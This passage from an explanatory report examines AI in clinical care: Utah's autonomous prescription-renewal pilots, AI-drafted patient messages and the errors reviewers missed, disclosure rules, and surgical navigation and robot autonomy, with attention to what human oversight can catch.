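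About three months into the pilot, the state reported it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it reported between the software and clinicians as minor to moderate at most (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). These results are reassuring about the software and physicians together, but they are little evidence of how the software would do alone, because a physician had to authorise every renewal. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside security test found potential weaknesses when users deliberately try to mislead the system.

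### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and to check whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

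The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician approved every renewal in the first stage. The physician's approval answers the board only during that stage. For the later stages, the state relies on the chatbot's interview, which it says mirrors a clinician's assessment. The underlying disagreement between the board and the state is whether a chatbot's questions count as reassessment.

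A visit can reveal things that a questionnaire misses. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash (Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*). The JAMA Health Forum commentary adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other preventive care.

However, many renewals involve no visit. In a policy memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that covering clinicians in primary care often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Some patients run out of their medicine. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting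 the prescription. Even if he is right, that share includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a quicker renewal would not help them much. It is not yet known whether the pilot gets more people to take their medicine.

### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the software could renew a prescription without consulting the patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that a recent blood test showed that their kidneys were failing, which can make the drug dangerous. The full record might also show a recent pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant.

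The May memo considers three options. The state could require either the record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. It could have Doctronic recommend both and ask patients who decline for their reasons. Or it could change nothing. The office recommended the second option.

About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the office feared that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. But the rule would have excluded only patients who had no accessible record and also declined the free appointment with a clinician.

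One of the three arguments for the recommendation is that other routes to a renewal also use limited information. Utah pharmacists, for instance, may give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber or a full record. The office concedes that this comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them. It also accepts that up-to-date records matter most for long-term disease, which Doctronic's renewals are meant to treat.

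Another argument is that a strict rule would add little safety, because the list of permitted medicines already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, which the memo gives as an example of a drug for which a kidney test is relevant. The memo also proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file and see a physician after about 90 days, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, have a blood test. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that the permitted drugs hardly need a record.

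The office also expects the pilot to produce useful data on how safe AI renewals are and on what stops patients from linking their records. It judges that the value of these data is likely to outweigh the remaining risks. But it considers those risks limited largely because of its other two arguments, so doubts about those arguments also apply to this one.

The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. It also set up a working group with the licensing board. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

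Human approval was still compulsory in the summer. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report of 6 July, stated that physicians reviewed all of Doctronic's refill orders and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October the state's published answers explained how a group of medicines could leave the first stage, without naming any that had. The first term of the agreement also ended that month, and any extension needed a new decision. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, however, advertises the company as the only one in the US whose AI may renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement allows this only after the first stage.

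### From a face scan to a first prescription

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced more pilots. One of them, August AI, resembles Doctronic. It will renew existing prescriptions for adults in a stable condition, after checking their identity, pharmacy records and drug interactions and screening them for suicidal thoughts. At first, a physician or other licensed prescriber will review each refill before the patient gets it.

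Nolla Health's pilot is a bigger step, because its software makes the initial assessment and chooses the treatment. It is also the clearest case so far of an image leading directly to a drug. The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe and uses the score and the history to choose a medicine. After the pilot's first stage, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy without waiting for a clinician.

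In the first stage, two physicians review every prescription before it goes out, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of the agreements, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). This stage covers the first 100 patients (HealthDay, 2026).

For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month.

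To advance, Nolla needs the state's approval. Its prescriptions must also match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a reason why the patient should not get the drug or needs a physician immediately. The method of counting could determine whether a system meets the 95% condition, since Doctronic's result was 91% by one count and 97% by another.

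Nolla's pilot also deals with one weakness of Doctronic's. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

The main protection is that the software can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and that some of the drugs are available without a prescription. A wrong cream usually does little harm and most mistakes are reversible, so treatment can be justified even when the diagnosis is less certain. However, the photographs leave out important information. Doctors generally advise against retinoid creams, a common acne treatment, during pregnancy, which a face scan cannot detect. The software could also mistake another condition for acne. Rosacea, for example, causes similar spots, and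 some acne creams irritate it.

### What 100 patients can show

If Nolla's first 100 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. Serious reactions to acne creams are so rare that this result would be likely even if the software chose badly. If one patient in 1,000 had such a reaction, 90% of groups of 100 would contain none. Two physicians will also have approved each prescription, so a clean record would be due to them as much as to the software.

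The agreement rate is more informative, because disagreements are common enough to count. Even so, software with a true agreement rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and software with a true rate of exactly 95% would fall short 38% of the time.

The test of hard stops may be the weakest, although "zero missed" sounds the strictest. Its strength depends on how many of the 100 patients have a reason for a hard stop. If only five do and the software catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Nolla could learn more by also testing the software on several hundred invented patients with known reasons for a hard stop, though they may describe their condition more clearly than real patients do.

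### Insulin pumps that set the dose

For years, software has adjusted doses of one drug, insulin, without a clinician approving each change. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. Software predicts where the level is heading and adjusts a pump to deliver more insulin, less or none, within programmed limits. A clinician helps choose the settings, and with most systems the wearer still enters meals.

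The evidence includes randomised trials. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues gave 112 people an automated system and 56 people a pump and sensor without the automation. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. The trial was too small to measure the rate of such rare events, but it compared glucose control with and without the software. The first results from Utah include no such comparison for any outcome.

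Insulin is more dangerous than most of the medicines on Doctronic's list, but its dosing is easier to automate. Each automatic adjustment is small, and the sensor soon shows whether it was right. Over 90 days, the software receives about 26,000 glucose readings and can adjust the dose after any of them, whereas a 90-day renewal of lisinopril is a single decision, and the software may receive no new information until the patient requests the next one. Without automation, people with diabetes work out most of their insulin doses themselves, so the software mainly replaces their calculations rather than a doctor's check.

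Renewal software could adopt part of this design by requiring a recent home blood pressure reading and a kidney test before renewing lisinopril, then prompting the patient for another reading a few weeks later. These checks would catch a dose that had become too strong or too weak, but they would miss a new pregnancy, or a drug that another doctor had stopped, unless someone asked or the software had access to the record.

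## Writing to patients

A mistaken message to a patient can cause harm because patients act on what they read. Someone told that their chest pain sounds like indigestion may stay at home, and no pharmacist checks the message for mistakes as they would a prescription.

Hospitals can use AI to write to patients in three ways, which differ mainly in who reads the text first.

| | What goes in | Who reads it before the patient | What nobody can take back |
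|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted reply | The patient's question and parts of the health record | A clinician, who edits and sends it | Advice the patient has already followed |
| Explanation of a report | A finished report, sometimes with the patient's question | A radiologist has approved the report, but perhaps nobody has read the explanation | A decision the patient made after misunderstanding the result |
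| Automatic result | A detector's score, a laboratory value or a report | Nobody | The shock of a false alarm, or the time lost after a false "normal" |

A drafted reply is advisory use if the clinician really judges it, and an automatic result is autonomous use. An explanation can be either.

### One flag, written for two people

Suppose software flags a woman's mammogram and adds a note for the radiologist: "Left breast, upper outer area, possible distortion, score above threshold." A radiologist who has the images on screen and knows that most flags are false needs little more before checking the area.

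If the programme sent the same words to the woman, she would not know whether "possible" meant 5% or 95%, whether to go to hospital that night, or whether anyone would call her. A more useful message might read:

> An area in your left breast needs a closer look. Most women we call back do not have cancer, but some do, so please come even if you feel well. We have booked more X-ray images and an ultrasound scan for next Tuesday at 10. It is safe to wait until then. If you have questions, phone the breast clinic and ask for the nurse on duty.

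A message to a patient also includes how uncertain and how urgent the finding is, what happens next and whom to contact. The detector supplies none of this. A booking system provides the appointment, a clinician advises that waiting is safe, and a nurse has to be available to answer the phone.

How worried the woman should be also depends on whether a reader has checked the flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, about 6% of those flagged had cancer, compared with over a third of those recalled after a reader's check. "Most women do not have cancer" is true of both groups, but the percentage for one would be badly wrong for the other.

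If the programme messaged every flagged woman without a reader, about ten times as many healthy women would receive the message and worry until further tests cleared them. The seven women whose cancers the software missed would read that their mammograms were normal. If one of them finds a lump four months later, she may put off seeing a doctor because she remembers the normal result. The programme can reduce that risk by adding to the message that a normal mammogram does not rule out cancer and that she should see a doctor about any change in her breasts.

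### Drafts that a clinician edits

Many patients write to their clinicians through a portal, a secure website or app linked to the health record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Clinicians often answer outside working hours. Some record systems, including Epic's, can now draft replies with a language model.

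Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each of 919 replies, clinicians could start from an AI draft or a blank page, but they could not send the draft directly to the patient. They started from the draft 529 times (58%). In 302 of those replies, the final text had less than a 10% word match with the draft, so the 58% figure overstates how useful the drafts were. Clinicians used more of the draft in the other 227, about a quarter of all replies.

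| Median | Blank page | Draft with at least a 10% match |
|---|---|---|
| Time before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Time writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total time | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of reply | 34 words | 54 words |

When clinicians used a draft, they spent less time writing but more time before they started, probably because they had to read it. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, and they may have kept the drafts that answered simple questions, so the comparison could make the software look more useful than it is. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of safe use, but they measured only text and time and did not count errors.

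Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, but many still felt less burdened. Hu and colleagues describe one pilot in which 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts and spent no less time on messages, yet their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, which would be a benefit even if it saved no time.

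AI drafts also tend to sound kinder than doctors' replies. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025), 49 clinicians rated replies without being told who had written each one. Replies from GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 3.6 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.1 for doctors' replies, with no clear difference in accuracy. The researchers point out that doctors, unlike the model, write under time pressure.

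A kind tone does not help much when the reply should have asked the patient for more information. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which used tests built from 146,000 exchanges at a US hospital, found that language models were particularly weak at this. A clinician might ask where the pain is or whether the patient has been taking the antibiotic, while the model guesses and gives advice. Lee (2025) also found that AI replies in primary care could be limited in gathering information and responding to emotion.

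Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing the drafts would need. Without special adaptation, drafts from three small models that a hospital could run itself covered about 26% of the content in clinicians' carefully written replies, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched those replies. A clinician who wanted exactly their own reply would have had to delete more than 90% of the draft. These figures overstate the editing needed in practice, because few clinicians would insist on exactly their own reply, and two good replies to the same question can differ a lot.

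In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues' *Editing with AI* (2025), nine ophthalmologists used a language model to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less work than editing its text by hand, but it introduced errors. Many of their edits adapted generic answers to local practice, which a model can't do unless someone has told it how the clinic works.

### Errors that clinicians sent on

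The best-known warning about unedited drafts comes from a 2023 experiment, reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists made 156 assessments of the drafts. They judged that the draft, if sent unedited, could cause severe harm in 11 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged the urgency of the problem or failed to convey it. Because the model is old and the patients were fictional, these figures don't estimate the risk in 2026.

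How the oncologists used the drafts may be more relevant today. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. When they wrote alone, the oncologists more often told the patient to come in or explained what they themselves would do. The drafts had more education and advice on self-care, and the edited versions kept much the same mix. Agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 when they wrote alone to 0.52 when they edited drafts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This consistency is an improvement when the draft is right, but several doctors may send the same mistake when it is wrong.

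Chen and colleagues suspected automation bias, and Biro and colleagues (2025) later ran a simulation to test whether doctors would catch errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of ketoacidosis, a diabetic emergency.

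At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the software, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. As with the laboratory experiments on radiologists, these rates may differ from those in daily work, since no real patient was waiting and more than a fifth of the drafts had a serious error.

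### Why missing words are hard to notice

Omissions are harder for an editor to catch than false statements, which the editor can check against the patient's record or medical knowledge. To notice an omission, the editor has to work out what a complete reply would contain and see what is missing, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save. Every sentence about stomach viruses in the ketoacidosis draft might have been true, but the draft was dangerous because it didn't say to take the child to hospital.

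In a milder case from the Dutch study, a patient who had had norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician advised four weeks and added that a high result might lead to further tests. An editor who checked the draft only for false statements could have corrected the number of weeks without mentioning the possibility of further tests.

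Research on AI-written notes of medical visits gives some idea of how common omissions are. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of these errors, 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm. Potentially major errors of each kind therefore affected about 0.6% of sentences, although one rate is a share of the notes and the other a share of the transcripts. The review also cites a direct comparison in which AI left out less than clinicians did but invented more. Since clinicians also leave things out, the software does not have to be perfect to be an improvement.

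In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, most physicians missed the false statements as well as the omissions, so it does not show that omissions are harder to catch. It does suggest that asking doctors to "review the draft" is not enough. Before showing the draft, a portal could prompt the clinician to record how urgent the message is, and then check that the reply contains an instruction that fits that urgency. This would resemble mammography protocols in which radiologists study the image before they switch on the software's marks. It would also take time, and the drafts have saved little time so far.

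### Explaining a report

In the United States, many patients now see their results before discussing them with a clinician. Federal rules that took effect in April 2021 discourage health organisations from holding results back, and *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (2026) reports that many now release them immediately. The great majority of patients prefer immediate release, even if they have to read the result alone.

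Patients have good reasons to want to see their results. A patient who hears nothing can't tell whether the result is normal, late or lost. If an abnormal result sits unread in a clinician's inbox, a patient who has seen it can phone and ask. But radiologists write their reports for other doctors. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that US radiology reports take about 13 years of schooling to read, while the average American adult reads at the level of someone with eight years. In *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (2026), patients say they want to be told plainly whether a result is normal and what it means.

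Magni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 shorten ten breast imaging reports to 50 words each. They showed 314 patients in Milan the original and the short version without saying which was which. Patients preferred the AI version in 63% of 2,965 comparisons, and in 62% even when the report described a finding that was probably cancer. Twenty physicians also assessed the texts and judged the AI version better for patients in 81% of their ratings.

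The comparison favored the AI version because the original was never meant for patients. The patients also judged other people's reports, and nobody tested whether they had understood them correctly. In about 10% of their ratings, physicians judged an AI version potentially misleading, although they found no major errors such as the wrong breast. A 50-word limit makes a text easy to read partly because it leaves things out, and a patient who has only the short version can't tell what is missing.

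Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) did test understanding in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*. They randomly assigned 803 people online to read either an original brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT. Readers of the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7 on a comprehension test, compared with 5.61 for readers of the original. Anxiety was the same in both groups, and people who understood more tended to be slightly more anxious. The participants were well educated and the report was not about them, so the study can't show how a frightened patient would respond. But it casts doubt on the idea that plain language alone will calm people.

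These studies also tested fixed texts. In Horr, Walther and colleagues' *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (2026), two radiologists reviewed the simplified report before any participant read it. A portal that automatically explains every report would produce a new text for each patient, and approving one text would not guarantee that the next was acceptable.

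### Answers and results that nobody checks first

*Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test in San Diego. Patients used a test version of the portal to ask an AI assistant about their own results, with no clinician in between. Of the 131 who completed the survey, about 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. The researchers checked some answers at first but did not log them or review them systematically, so the study measured satisfaction but did not establish whether the answers were safe. Three of the authors worked for Epic, which makes the portal.

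One patient asked how much to worry about polyps found during a colonoscopy. One polyp was benign but large enough to need continued surveillance, so an answer that said only that it was benign could have led the patient to skip the next colonoscopy. According to the researchers, Epic now tests the assistant on thousands of simulated conversations, which another AI system grades and people periodically audit. This should find common failures, but the grading system may miss mistakes that it would also make, as the checking models seemed to do in the Charité experiment on medical records.

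Whether an unchecked explanation is worth the risk depends on what the patient would get otherwise. If the hospital already releases raw reports at once, the alternative may be a page of jargon or a public chatbot that has no access to the patient's history, so a mostly reliable explanation could help. If a breast screening programme already sends clear letters after two radiologists have read the images, an automatic message would replace a checked result with an unchecked one, and the only benefit would be that the woman hears a few days sooner.

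A hospital could send normal results automatically and have a clinician call about abnormal ones. This spares patients from reading about a cancer alone on a phone. However, patients would soon learn that normal results arrive within an hour, and anyone still waiting the next day would fear bad news. *Don’t Worry, We’ll Call You* (2026) recommends that, when ordering a test, clinicians explain what the patient might see in the portal, and how and when someone will be in touch. This can't correct a wrong result, but it lets the patient know whom to expect a call from.

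Patients may not welcome a result that no person has checked. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a survey by the UK's Royal College of Radiologists in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. The paper recommends that hospitals label AI-generated reports, let patients opt out, and tell them how to get a radiologist's opinion.

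### California's disclosure rule

Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed.

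The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, since patients may like AI-written messages less when they are labeled. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 people in which respondents preferred AI-written replies to those from physicians, but were slightly less satisfied when they knew AI was involved. A clinic that wants to avoid that drop has to pay a clinician to read the messages, and even an imperfect reader will catch some errors.

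But the rule treats a quick glance the same as a careful review. The physicians who sent the ketoacidosis draft unchanged had the chance to review it. If a California doctor did the same with a real message, the clinic could leave off both the label and the instructions for reaching a person. The parent would then have less reason to question the advice than if no doctor had been involved. California could partly fix this by requiring the contact instructions on every clinical message, whether or not a doctor has reviewed it.

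The rule covers only generative AI. It probably does not apply to a detector that uses a score to choose between two standard letters, because the detector creates no new text. A woman could therefore receive a "normal" mammogram letter that no person had checked, without being told that software had made the decision.

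## Guiding and performing surgery

Surgeons can use image-analysis software to decide whether to operate, to see where a tumour or an artery lies during the operation, or to control an instrument. A team may have weeks to catch a mistake in the decision to operate, but less than a second for one in a blade's movement. The table gives rough times for planned surgery.

| Use of the software | Example of an error | Time available for a check | Time from acting on the error to irreversible harm |
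|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to operate | It classifies a harmless lump as cancer | Days or weeks | Days or weeks, until the operation starts |
| Showing anatomy | It draws an artery in the wrong place | Minutes, if the surgeon pauses before cutting | Seconds |
| Moving an instrument | It closes the scissors on the wrong duct | Minutes if the robot waits for approval, otherwise under a second | Under a second |

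Before surgery, a biopsy or a second opinion can correct a wrong decision to operate. Once the operation has begun, the surgeon has to check the software using what is available in the operating room.

There is little evidence yet on how guidance software affects operations. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Haimovich and Fazel (2026) discuss a systematic review of AI for hysteroscopy, a procedure in which a doctor views the inside of the womb through a camera to examine it or operate. Most of the review's 19 studies used past cases from a single centre, and only one was a randomised trial that measured how a procedure went. They also warn against treating accuracy per image as accuracy per patient. If software labels 95 of 100 images correctly, the five errors could all be in images from the only patient with cancer.

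### A wrong overlay, second by second

Some guidance systems use an earlier scan to draw hidden structures over the live camera view. Suppose a surgeon is removing a liver tumour and the display shows an artery below the surface. The liver has changed shape since the scan, so the real artery is 6 mm closer to the knife than the drawn one. The surgeon cuts towards the artery at 2 mm per second and plans to stop 5 mm short of where it is drawn. These figures are invented.

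| Time | Distance to drawn artery | Distance to real artery | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 mm | 6 mm | The surgeon starts to cut |
| 2.5 s | 7 mm | 1 mm | The surgeon sees the tissue pulsing |
| 3.0 s | 6 mm | 0 mm | The knife reaches the artery |
| 3.2 s | 5.6 mm | 0.4 mm past its edge | The surgeon's hand stops |

The surgeon sees the warning sign half a second before the injury but needs 0.7 seconds to react. The surgeon can stop in time only if the sign appears farther from the artery than the knife travels during the reaction time. Here the sign appears 1 mm from the artery, but the knife moves at 2 mm per second and travels 1.4 mm before the surgeon can react. At half the speed, it would travel 0.7 mm and stop just short of the artery. Even then, a surgeon who trusts the display might ignore the pulsing, because the screen shows the artery several millimetres away.

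An ultrasound probe on the liver could have shown the real artery before the cut. Even if the scan took 30 seconds, ten times as long as the sequence that led to the injury, the surgeon would not be cutting during it. A planned pause before each risky cut therefore protects the patient better than an instruction to watch carefully while cutting.

### Injury reports about a navigation system

Ear, nose and throat surgeons use navigation systems that show an instrument's position on a scan of the patient's head. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News, examined reports to the FDA about one of these, the TruDi Navigation System. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced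 that TruDi would use machine learning. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

According to the reports, at least ten people suffered injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for instruments inside a patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, blaming the AI. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them.

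Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury.

The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so the increase could reflect more use of TruDi rather than a higher rate of reports per operation. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot by themselves establish blame.

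Even a higher rate per operation would not prove that the AI was responsible. Acclarent has said the AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses. A navigation system can show an instrument in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as the scan no longer lining up with the patient's head. If TruDi stored the scan and instrument positions from each operation, investigators could replay them with and without the AI to see whether the error remained.

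Reuters also counted at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list. At least 115 mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have nothing to do with AI, but some could involve software errors that nobody recognised, because a surgeon who injures an artery may not know whether the display was wrong.

### Levels of autonomy

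With a navigation system, the surgeon moves the instrument by hand. Surgical robots move it mechanically, but most do so only as the surgeon directs. The 2026 review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* describes six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed for these robots in 2017. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scale, without level 0, to classify 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023.

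| Level | What the robot does | US-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing on its own | Not on Lee's scale |
| 1: robot assistance | Helps with movements that the surgeon controls continuously | 42 |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preset action for a specific task | 4 |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and acts once the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes decisions during the operation while a surgeon supervises | 0 |
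| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without a surgeon | 0 |

The da Vinci robot, which surgeons control from a console, is at level 1. The three robots at level 3 prepare bone for joint implants, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles. Recent AI had little to do with their rating, since FDA documents reported machine learning in only two of the 49 robots, neither at level 3. The count ends in December 2023, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, still relied on it and reported no level 4 or 5 robots in clinical use.

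Reviewers disagree on how autonomous some surgical machines are. *Surgery 4.0* places bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4, because they remove tissue themselves once the surgeon has set the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0.

A surgical robot's role is clearer when we ask who does each job. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that separates generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With a bone-milling robot, the software generates a plan, the surgeon approves it, the robot cuts and the surgeon watches. The surgeon can study the plan without time pressure, and it stays valid during the operation because bone keeps its shape. Soft tissue moves and stretches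 whenever an instrument touches it, so a robot has to keep adjusting its plan.

### Eight pig gallbladders

A team led from Johns Hopkins University built a robot that adjusts to soft tissue. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. One AI model gives instructions in words, including corrections when something goes wrong, and another turns them into movements. The system learned by imitating about 16,000 demonstrations, according to ZME Science.

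The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human help, although ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* explains that the robot did only the clipping and cutting, a sequence of 17 tasks, though some coverage called this a full operation. It grasped the gallbladder, identified the duct and artery, clipped them and cut them with scissors. It did not have to enter an abdomen or free the gallbladder from the liver.

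Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. If surgeons cut the wrong duct in three of every 1,000 operations, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without that error to show it was no worse.

A failed grasp does little harm on a dead organ, because the robot can let go and try again. In a living patient, it might tear the tissue and start bleeding that hides the duct from the camera. *Robot performs autonomous cholecystectomy using video training, voice feedback* (Danford, 2025) describes how the researchers varied the robot's starting position and used blood-like dyes. Dye tests whether the robot can cope with tissue that looks different, but it doesn't keep flowing as blood does from a cut.

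The dead organs also did not move with breathing. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes a surgeon using remote-controlled humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from two live pigs. The pigs' breathing and slight drift in the robots kept shifting the points around which the instruments pivoted. Surgeons also cannot learn from a dead organ whether bile would leak or an infection would develop days later.

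Later work from the same Johns Hopkins laboratory shows how much such robots depend on their training. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on an artificial gallbladder and on surgical videos, then had them cut a clipped duct or artery on real gallbladders outside the body. The best result was 14 successes in 20 trials on normal anatomy, and 10 in 20 when the duct and artery had swapped places or were still partly covered. Models trained only on the artificial gallbladder sometimes approached the wrong tube, and adding videos made this less common. These models had no exact recordings of robot movements on real tissue to learn from, so their lower success rates do not contradict the earlier result. But living patients also vary in anatomy, and cutting the wrong tube has severe consequences.

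### A learned robot in live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues, a team from Seoul, reported an experiment on live rabbits in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They trained a model on 849 recordings of a surgeon's instruments during appendix operations on four rabbits. The model then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Rosota, a Seoul company.

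The robot removed the appendix in three of the four animals. Each time, it went from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. It cut by electrosurgery, which uses an electric current passed through the tissue to heat it until it separates. All four animals survived the week of observation.

The surgeon placed the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to choose which of four phases the model would carry out. The researchers had also built software to recognise the phase from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random. The robot could therefore carry out the movements, but the surgeon still had to decide when to cut.

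Autonomous surgery remains experimental for patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reported no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) reported that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals.

### Taking back control

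Axel Krieger, who worked on the Johns Hopkins robot, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise it and could always stop it and take over. To do that, the surgeon has to notice the error, understand what the robot was doing, take the controls and choose a safe next move. Software can make this harder by moving the instruments quickly. The rabbit robot's controller allowed speeds of up to 50 mm per second. At that speed, an instrument would travel 35 mm during the 0.7-second reaction time in the liver example.

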